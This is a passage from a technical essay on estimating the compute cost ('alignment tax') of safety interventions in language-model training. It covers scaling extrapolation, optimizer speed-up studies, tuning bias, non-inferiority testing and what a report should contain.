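Small runs can rank two recipes correctly and still give the wrong multiple. If an intervention has a multiple of 1.05 in small models and 3 in the full-size model, the small runs rank it correctly against the baseline but greatly understate the extra compute it needs. The 80% figure is also an average over all pairs, including pairs of very different collections. A recipe that needs only slightly more compute than its baseline performs almost the same, and such close pairs are the easiest to rank incorrectly.

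Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting scaling laws to several small sizes and extrapolating to the largest. None predicted the winner more accurately than a ranking at a single size that used the same compute. They measured only how often the predicted winner was correct, not how well a multiple can be extrapolated, but the result suggests that the noise added by fitting a trend can offset the benefit of reducing bias.

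### How optimizer speed-ups shrank

Research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters during training, offers more direct evidence because its results are compute multiples. Researchers who propose a new optimizer usually report a speed-up, which is how many times as much training the standard optimizer, AdamW, would need to reach the same loss. A speed-up of 2 corresponds to M = 0.5.

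*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten optimizers that earlier papers had typically claimed were 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of those papers had used the same AdamW recipe as their baseline. Changing only the recipe's learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, so a poorly tuned baseline alone could produce a claimed speed-up of 2. Wen and colleagues therefore tuned each optimizer separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved the loss noticeably. To measure the speed-ups, they fitted AdamW's loss against the amount of training data at each model size, then used the fit to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each competitor. None was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

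The speed-ups also fell as models grew. For Muon and SOAP, two of the best alternatives, the speed-up was 1.3 to 1.4 in the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, and about 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. If training data grows in proportion to model size, the larger models take about 85 times as much compute. With enough seeds at the smallest size, a researcher could have put a tight interval around 1.4 that excluded the 1.1 measured at 1.2 billion parameters. A scaling law that Wen and colleagues fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon will do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

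The speed-ups of the best optimizers fell with model size but rose with the number of training tokens per parameter, so they did not depend on total compute alone. A developer who plans to train the full-size model on 100 tokens per parameter should therefore not measure the tax in ablation runs that use 20.

However, *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (Qiu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) disputes the decline. Qiu, Chen and colleagues tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then used theoretical and empirical rules to adjust the learning rate and weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small) for wider models. With these rules, Muon, SOAP and a third optimizer called Shampoo kept a speed-up of about 1.4 in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. When they instead adjusted Muon's settings by a rule that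 works well for AdamW, its speed-up at the largest size fell below 1.1. Muon therefore appeared to save almost 30% of the compute or less than 10%, depending on how its settings changed with model size.

The two groups checked their largest models differently. Wen and colleagues used smaller models to predict the best settings for their 1.2-billion-parameter model. They confirmed the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. If the prediction was less accurate for Muon, they underestimated Muon's speed-up. Qiu and colleagues tried halving and doubling the learning rate and weight decay of all four optimizers and found no improvement.

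*On the Optimizer Dependence of Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) estimates that differences in how well researchers tune AdamW can shift a measured speed-up by 0.2 to 0.3, most of the difference between 1.4 and 1.1. It still favors a real decline with scale as the main explanation. The evidence so far does not settle which explanation is right, but two careful studies differ by a factor of 1.27, far more than the variation between seeds would lead one to expect.

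### Tuning bias

If one recipe is tuned less well than the other, every repeat of the experiment contains the same error, so more repeats narrow the interval around a biased multiple. Under-tuning the treated recipe makes the tax look too large, while under-tuning the baseline can hide a tax or make it look like a gain.

Optimizer researchers have usually tuned their new method more carefully than the baseline. A developer measuring an alignment tax is more likely to make the opposite mistake, because the baseline has had years of tuning and the treated recipe inherits its settings. That error may be safer for capability, but it could lead the developer to reject a useful intervention.

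The bias can easily be larger than the tax. In one example from Wen and colleagues, smaller batches and a longer warm-up (the initial period in which the learning rate rises) reduced a small AdamW model's loss from 3.298 to 3.263, even though the starting settings already included a well-chosen learning rate. If loss is inversely proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.1, the improvement is worth about 11% of compute. With an exponent of 0.05, which Qiu and colleagues cite as the low end of published estimates, it is worth 24%.

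Tuning bias can also look like a trend with scale. The best settings change with model size, so if the treated recipe is tuned only at the smallest size, its settings may be further from optimal in larger models. Its proportional compute overhead would then appear to increase with scale even if the true multiple is constant.

Even a tuned baseline can be weak if something else in the set-up is unusual. The experiments on Sophia, another optimizer, used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but the software did not fully shuffle the training data. This made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would be with shuffled data. Wen and colleagues found no significant speed-up from Sophia in their set-up for models below 500 million parameters.

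The developer should give both recipes the same search budget at every scale. At the largest ablation size, it should also train each recipe with its most important settings doubled and halved. If any of these runs is clearly better than the run with the chosen settings, the tuning is not finished. Even a thorough search leaves some error. Wen and colleagues ignored improvements in loss of 0.003 or less, which are equivalent to 1 to 2% of compute at the exponents above. A similar search therefore could not support a claim about a 1% tax.

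The right settings for a small model can depend on what the developer wants to learn. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that when small models were trained at standard learning rates, their ranking of datasets had a correlation below 0.75 with the ranking from larger models. With much lower learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92. Lower rates therefore help with choosing a dataset, but they are risky for estimating a compute multiple, because a model trained this way may not make the best use of its compute. Its loss would then be a poor point for fitting a scaling curve.

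### Why a true multiple changes with scale

Suppose the loss of each recipe, above a shared irreducible loss, is a power law in compute, with exponent γ_b for the baseline and γ_t for the treated recipe. Setting the two losses equal and solving for the baseline's compute gives

log10 M = constant + (1 − γ_t/γ_b) × log10 C

The logarithm of the multiple is therefore linear in the logarithm of compute, with zero slope only if the exponents are equal. With γ_b = 0.100 and γ_t = 0.095, log10 M rises by 0.05 for every tenfold increase in compute. A multiple of 1.05 in the ablation runs becomes 1.48 in a model with 1,000 times as much compute. Detecting such a difference in exponents requires ablation runs at more than one size.

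Gundlach and colleagues found a large difference of this kind between Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network. They trained models with up to 29 million parameters. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a loss of 3.4 above the irreducible part, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Extending the two curves to the compute developers used in 2023 gave a factor of 352 for the switch from LSTMs to an early Transformer.

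*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes from this work that a constant multiplier is the wrong model of algorithmic progress. That is convincing for the change from LSTMs to Transformers, but most of the changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested behaved differently. A modern Transformer and one without its post-2017 improvements had nearly identical scaling exponents, so the multiple between them was roughly constant. Gundlach and colleagues also concede that LSTMs might scale better than their experiments suggest if they were tuned enough at every size.

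They also found that improvements overlap. Multiplying the gains from separate ablations predicted a combined gain of 21.7 over the LSTM, but the measured gain was 7.9. A full-size recipe often includes changes that the ablation runs lacked, and an intervention's multiple could depend on those changes as well as on compute.

Few safety studies have measured how the compute penalty changes with scale. Shilov and colleagues measured the penalty on general knowledge at only one model size. In a separate experiment, they removed Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining parameters as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, but this shows how the method's benefit changes, not its compute penalty. Rathi and Radford calculated the slowdown in medicine separately for each model size and found that it grew with compute. The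 same calculation for other subjects would show how the penalty changes there.

Filtering can help at small scale and hurt at large scale. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared raw web text with five filtered versions of it. They started with a sample of 670 million tokens and trained each model on it repeatedly. With little compute, the raw text gave the worst results. With 330 million parameters or more and enough training, it beat all five filtered versions. Large models seem able to learn something from poor text without being harmed much by it, and a filter eventually leaves them with too little text to train on.

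The reversal came later when the raw sample was larger. A model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass through a sample of 670 million tokens before raw text beat one of the standard filters, but about ten passes through a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues extrapolated this pattern to a 240-trillion-token collection and predicted a reversal at about 10³⁰ operations, roughly 2,000 times the compute of the largest current training runs by the estimate they cite. Their two fitting methods agree closely, but the prediction could be far off because it extrapolates sample size by a factor of 24,000.

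These filters remove low-quality text, but a safety filter, which removes hazardous text, also reduces the supply of data. In a short ablation run, the developer has more text than the model can use, so removing some of it may not hurt performance. If the full-size run uses all the available text, the same filter could hurt performance. Mohri and colleagues show how to test for this at small scale by shrinking the pool of text along with the model.

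### A prediction interval for the full-size model

A developer who wants to estimate the multiple at full scale can follow these steps:

1. Train both recipes at three or more levels of compute, as far apart as the budget allows. Tune them equally at each level, and keep the tokens per parameter and the scarcity of data close to those of the full-size run.
2. Calculate log10 M and its standard error at each level.
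3. Fit a straight line to log10 M against log10 C.
4. Extend the line to the full-size run and calculate a prediction interval, which covers the true multiple at that scale and not just the position of the line.
5. State the extrapolation factor, which is the compute of the full-size run divided by that of the largest ablation run.

If log10 M has the same standard error e at each of K levels, and x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, the variance of the prediction at the target x* is

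e² × [ 1/K + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(x_i − x̄)² ] + ω²

The term in brackets grows with the square of the distance from the middle of the ablation runs. ω covers only departures of the true multiple from the line. The formula assumes that errors at different levels are independent. If all the multiples come from one fitted baseline curve, the developer should bootstrap the whole calculation instead.

Suppose a developer runs ablations at 10²⁰, 10²¹ and 10²² operations and measures log10 M as 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, so M is 1.05, 1.07 and 1.15. Each value of log10 M has a standard error of 0.01, known from earlier experiments. The full-size run will use 10²⁴ operations, so the extrapolation factor is 100. The fitted line rises by 0.02 for every tenfold increase in compute and reaches 0.097 at the target.

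| Method | Estimate of M at full scale | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the three levels, assuming a constant multiple | 1.09 | 1.06 to 1.12 |
| Largest ablation only | 1.15 | 1.10 to 1.20 |
| Straight line, ω = 0 | 1.25 | 1.13 to 1.38 |
| Straight line, ω = 0.02 | 1.25 | 1.09 to 1.43 |

Averaging the three levels gives the narrowest interval but ignores the trend. The interval's upper end, 1.12, is below the multiple the developer has already measured at 10²² operations.

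The result depends heavily on knowing the standard errors. If the developer had to estimate them from the scatter of three points around the line, only one degree of freedom would remain, and the multiplier would be 12.7 instead of 1.96. The interval would run from 0.70 to 2.2. Three levels are therefore a minimum, and are useful only if the run-to-run spread is known from elsewhere.

A fourth pair of recipes at 10²³ operations, measured as precisely as the others, would cut the fitted line's standard error at the target scale from 0.022 to 0.012. About three times as many runs at the original three levels would achieve the same reduction with less compute. But only the extra level would shorten the extrapolation to a factor of 10 and show whether the trend is still straight at 10²³.

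Sharing parameters between recipes can stabilize the fit. *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers* (2026) found that the data poorly determined separate Chinchilla formulas for each optimizer. It proposes one formula with the same exponents for all of them, in which each optimizer only rescales the effective model size and amount of data. For compute-optimal models, though, this makes the multiple the same at every scale. The fit is more stable partly because it rules out the change with scale that the developer is trying to measure, so its interval is valid at full scale only if the multiple really is constant.

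ω has to be estimated from experience. The developer can leave out the largest ablation, predict its multiple from the smaller ones, and compare. In the example, the first two levels predict 0.04 at 10²² operations and the measured value is 0.06. Noise alone would give this difference a standard error of 0.024, so the prediction passes the check, but the check provides little information. Heineman and colleagues similarly argue that, for scaling laws that predict benchmark scores, noise in the large model's own score limits how small a prediction error anyone can verify. Checks over many interventions would be more informative than any single one.

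Without such a record, the developer can report the interval for several values of ω. The dispute over Muon is a reason to include large ones. In the example, the developer could report M = 1.25 at 10²⁴ operations, extrapolated 100-fold from ablations at three scales, with a 95% prediction interval of 1.09 to 1.43 for ω = 0.02 and 0.98 to 1.6 for ω = 0.05. The interval for ω = 0.05 no longer excludes a multiple of 1.

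## Testing and reporting a claim of little or no tax

Suppose both recipes in the earlier invented experiment had scored exactly the same. The standard error of the gap would still be 0.81 points, so its 95% interval would run from −1.6 to 1.6. That interval corresponds to compute multiples from 0.69 to 1.44 at a slope of 10 points per tenfold increase in compute, and from 0.30 to 3.4 at a slope of 3. Even on the steeper curve, the developer could truthfully report "no significant difference" for an intervention that wastes almost a third of its compute. An experiment with fewer runs and questions is also more likely to give this result, because its standard error is larger.

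Claims about compressed models, which store their parameters with fewer bits, often have this weakness. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, checked 16 published claims that a compressed model was about as good as the original. None came with a threshold, set in advance, for how large a difference would count as negligible. Singh also collected 1,707 public comparisons of compressed models with their originals. In about 71% of them, the data neither showed a difference nor ruled out one of 2 points.

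### Non-inferiority testing

Medical researchers have a standard method for showing that a new treatment is not much worse than an old one. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide beforehand how much worse the new treatment may be, and claim success only if the whole confidence interval is better than that margin. For an alignment tax, the steps are:

1. Before training the treated models, choose the largest compute multiple that would be acceptable.
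2. Convert it to a margin in points, which is s × log10 M. A 10% tax at a slope of 10 gives 0.41 points.
3. Measure the gap and its 95% interval.
4. Claim that the tax is acceptable only if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

With a standard error of 0.81 points, the treated model would have to outscore the baseline by 1.2 points to pass. With 23 runs of each recipe and a run-to-run spread of 0.5 points, the standard error falls to 0.15, and a measured gap of zero passes. If the intervention has no tax, this design passes 80% of the time. If the true tax is 5%, the expected gap is half the margin, and an 80% chance of passing requires 97 runs per recipe.

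Cuzick and Sasieni (2022) report in *Interpreting the results of noninferiority trials* that European and American drug regulators generally recommend the 95% interval. Singh uses a 90% interval, which would reduce the 23 runs to 19. Singh also tests for equivalence, meaning that the difference is small in both directions. For a margin of 2 points on MMLU, Singh calculates that a typical compressed model needs 2,164 questions for 80% power, but the formula gives that power only for a test in one direction. With the same number of questions, an equivalence test has about 60% power, and reaching 80% would take about 39% more questions. The formula is correct for a developer worried only about a tax, who needs to test just one direction.

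A margin of 2 points is generous when converted to compute, allowing a multiple of 1.6 at a slope of 10 and 4.6 at a slope of 3. Setting the margin in compute also prevents a developer from passing the test with an insensitive benchmark. Two models that both guess will have nearly equal scores, but the slope will be close to zero, so the margin in points will be too.

If the slope has a standard error SE_s, independent of the error in the gap, the developer can include it in the test. With m as the logarithm of the largest acceptable multiple, the intervention passes if

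gap − m × s + 1.96 × √(SE_gap² + m² × SE_s²) < 0

As noted earlier, the error in the slope hardly matters for a tax as small as 10%.

### Choosing the margin

Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, suggests asking how much worse than the old treatment the new one could be and still be acceptable, given its benefits. Similarly, a developer could reasonably accept a larger tax for an intervention that greatly reduces the chance of scheming than for one with a small or doubtful benefit.

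Axelsson also describes a problem called biocreep. If treatment B is slightly worse than A, and C slightly worse than B, then B and C may each pass their own trials even though C is much worse than A. Five successive interventions that each need 10% more compute could together need 61% more. The developer should therefore also compare the latest recipe with the original baseline.

Passing a margin chosen after the results are known is weak evidence, because almost any result passes if the margin is wide enough. *PRISM* (2026), a study of interventions on models that use tools, applies a margin of 7 points and states that it chose this margin after inspecting the main outcomes. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin its data support. For an alignment tax, this is the upper confidence limit on M, which readers can compare with their own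 tolerance.

### How this differs from a test for any difference

*When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a compressed model is any worse than its original. It uses a one-sided version of the sign test described earlier, which counts only the questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

The next table shows the results of both tests for three of their comparisons, which use 8-bit number formats on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The non-inferiority margin is 0.41 points, based on an assumed slope of 10.

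| Model and format | Drop (points) | p-value for any drop | Upper end of 95% interval | Significant drop? | Within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, FP8 | −0.04 | 0.60 | 0.33 | No | Yes |
| 70B, FP8-dynamic | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.45 | No | No |
| 70B, KV-FP8 | 0.29 | 0.03 | 0.56 | Yes | No |

Reporting only "no significant difference" for the middle row would hide that the data are compatible both with no loss and with a loss above the margin. With a margin of 1 point, the last model would pass even though it is significantly worse, because a real loss can still be small enough to tolerate. These comparisons are between finished models, so the intervals don't include variation between training runs.

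Cuzick and Sasieni describe a similar case in TARGIT-A, a trial of radiotherapy given during breast cancer surgery. The non-inferiority margin was 2.5 percentage points of additional local recurrence after five years. The 95% interval for the increase was 0.33 to 2.09 points, so the treatment was both non-inferior and significantly worse. With all the available follow-up, the increase was 3.2 points, above the margin. An intervention could likewise pass at the ablation scale but have an unacceptable tax at full size.

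### Many benchmarks and checkpoints

A developer who tests seven independent benchmarks for any difference, each at the 5% level, has a 30% chance of at least one false alarm. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each benchmark needs a p-value of at most about 0.7% to count as a difference. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/7, the next with 5%/6, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

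These corrections protect against falsely reporting a tax. They also make it easier to report "no significant tax", so they are the wrong safeguard when the developer hopes to show that the tax is small. In a non-inferiority test, the correction has to widen the intervals. *PRISM* does this by using 98% intervals for its five claims of equivalence. If the developer claims success only when every benchmark passes, no correction is necessary, but success is much less likely. With an 80% chance of passing each of seven independent benchmarks, the chance of passing all seven is 21%.

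Reporting the worst benchmark exaggerates the tax. If seven benchmarks each have a standard error of 1 point and there is no tax, the largest measured loss will average 1.35 points. At a slope of 3, that looks like a multiple of 2.8. Kübler and colleagues correct for this by simulation. They replace each disagreement with a coin flip, find the largest standardized drop across the benchmarks, and repeat this many times to see how often chance produces a drop as large as the one they measured.

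An average can hide a loss on one benchmark. For one compressed 8-billion-parameter model, Kübler and colleagues found a pooled drop of 0.11 points, with an upper limit of about 0.36, but the test of the worst benchmark was significant (p = 0.014).

Choosing the treated model's best checkpoint understates the tax, as it does when training to a target, so the developer should set one rule for choosing checkpoints under both recipes before scoring.

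### Combining benchmarks with different slopes

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained models to refuse harmful requests by having each learn from a copy of itself that had safety instructions. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the average of five reasoning benchmarks rose from 84.0 to 86.6. The rise came entirely from two programming benchmarks. Scores on the other three fell, by 0.4 points on GSM8K, 0.6 on MATH500 and 2.2 on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

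The sizes of these losses in points are also a poor guide to how much compute they represent. Suppose MATH500 and GPQA both follow the logistic curve from the section on curve fitting, with an invented steepness of 1.5 and guessing scores of zero and 25%, respectively. The fall from 97.0 to 96.4 on MATH500 then gives M = 1.34, while the larger fall on GPQA, from 58.8 to 56.6, gives M = 1.20. Each point on MATH500 takes much more compute because the scores are so close to the ceiling.

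Dividing an average gap by an average slope doesn't solve the problem, because it weights each benchmark by its slope. In an invented example, a knowledge benchmark has a slope of 12 and no gap, and a mathematics benchmark has a slope of 3 and a gap of 1.5 points. The average gap is 0.75 and the average slope is 7.5, which gives M = 1.26. Converting each gap to a multiple before averaging gives 1 and 3.2. Their equally weighted average on the log scale is M = 1.8, but the two separate figures are more informative than either average.

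If the benchmarks' multiples agree within their errors, the developer can pool them more precisely by giving each value of log10 M a weight of 1/(noise in decades)². With e_j as the standard error of the gap on benchmark j, this is the same as

pooled log10 M = Σ(gap_j × s_j / e_j²) / Σ(s_j² / e_j²)

This form never divides by a single benchmark's slope, so it avoids the problem of averaging noisy ratios. A benchmark with a flat curve can stay in the calculation, where it has almost no weight. The developer should still list it separately, with an interval that has no upper limit, because omitting it would give readers the impression that the experiment had bounded the tax on every ability it tested. Errors on different benchmarks are usually correlated because they come from the same training runs, so the interval for the pooled multiple should come from a bootstrap that resamples whole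 runs.

### A published claim of a minimal tax

Tice and colleagues call the effect of their alignment documents on general capabilities marginal. They tested adding the documents throughout training, only during midtraining (roughly the last tenth), or only in a short extra stage at the end. The table shows each version's change from the baseline in percentage points, after all the models had the same chat training.

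| Benchmark | Baseline score | Throughout | Midtraining only | End only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53 | −2 | −6 | −6 |
| ARC Easy | 85 | −11 | −2 | −2 |
| GSM8K | 35 | −5 | +2 | +1 |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 66 | −11 | −8 | −3 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| PopQA (facts) | 11 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | −2 | −1 | −1 |
| Average | 49.3 | −4.6 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

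Each column comes from one training run, and the capability scores have no intervals. The error bars on the misalignment results cover only differences between prompts. MMLU fell by 6 points in two of the three versions, though Tice and colleagues state that it stayed largely consistent. With 14,042 questions, the standard error from question sampling is at most about 0.6 points for this gap, so the choice of questions can't explain the fall, but variation between training runs might.

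Tice and colleagues give two reasons not to worry about having only one run. They suggest that a different data order may have caused some of the changes, and they cite evidence that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. These reasons conflict, because if training is stable, the losses are probably real.

Their other models provide a rough check. They also trained models on text with most discussion of AI removed. Adding the same alignment documents throughout training on this filtered text lowered the average by only 1.1 points, compared with 4.6 on unfiltered text. If the true effect is the same in both cases, the difference suggests a run-to-run spread of about 1.7 points in the average. The 4.6-point loss would then have a 95% interval from about −0.2 to 9.3 points, although a single comparison gives a very poor estimate of the spread. Adding documents about *misaligned* AIs throughout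 training lowered the average by 3.3 points. Some of the loss may therefore come from adding synthetic text of any kind, or from chance, rather than from the alignment content.

The paper can't establish a compute multiple because it has no scaling curve. Comparing the baseline with Llama 2 7B doesn't provide a usable slope either. Llama 2 was trained on about four times as many tokens but averaged lower, at 45%, so a line through the two models would slope downwards. Readers can still calculate how steep the curve would have to be for a given multiple. If the measured losses are accurate, the multiple is below 2 only if the average rises by more than 15 points per tenfold increase in compute for the first version, or more than 6 for the last. A 10% tax would require slopes of 110 and 45 points, which are implausible.

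The evidence therefore doesn't show whether the tax is small or large in compute. It does support a more modest claim, which Tice and colleagues also make, that the capability losses are too small to explain the large fall in misaligned choices.

### What to report

According to *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, reporting guidelines say that researchers should state the margin, how they chose it, the sample size calculation, and whether the interval is one-sided or two-sided. Singh proposes a similar standard for compressed models, which includes the share of questions on which the two models disagree and the results on individual questions. Miller recommends a table of paired differences with their standard errors, intervals and correlations. An estimate of an alignment tax should be reported with these items and several more,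 because it also depends on a slope and on scale.

| What to report | What a reader can do if it is missing |
|---|---|
| The estimand, which is the exact quantity the study estimates: this benchmark or the ability behind it, two finished models or two recipes, and the amount of compute | Treat the result as a comparison of two finished models on these questions |
| How the developer tuned each recipe | If only the baseline had careful tuning, treat M as probably too high, so that an upper limit still holds. A poorly tuned baseline could hide a tax |
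| The number of runs of each recipe at each scale, and their spread | With one run of each, divide the gap by 2.8. Chance could explain the gap if the run-to-run spread is larger than the result |
| The paired error of the gap, adjusted for groups of related questions | Calculate the unpaired error from the scores and the number of questions. For independent questions it is normally too large, so it gives a cautious interval |
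| The slope and its standard error | Calculate the slope that the claim requires, or find a smaller baseline model that the treated model still beats. The ratio of their compute is an upper bound on M, noise aside |
| The interval on M, and the largest acceptable M chosen in advance | Calculate the interval from the gap, the slope and their errors, and compare its upper end with one's own tolerance |
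| The extrapolation factor to the full-size run | Apply the estimate only at the scale of the ablation runs |

Readers can't always combine the bounds in the right-hand column. A reader who knows neither the run-to-run spread nor the slope can't put an upper limit on M, however many questions the benchmark has.

A complete report could read as follows, with invented numbers: "We trained 23 models with each recipe, tuned equally, at 10²² operations. The treated recipe scored 0.05 points lower (95% interval −0.24 to 0.34, including question-sampling error). The baseline gains 10 ± 0.5 points per tenfold increase in compute, so M is 1.01 (95% interval 0.95 to 1.08). The whole interval is below the limit of 1.10 that we set before training. The full-size run will use 100 times as much compute, and we have not tested whether M changes with scale."
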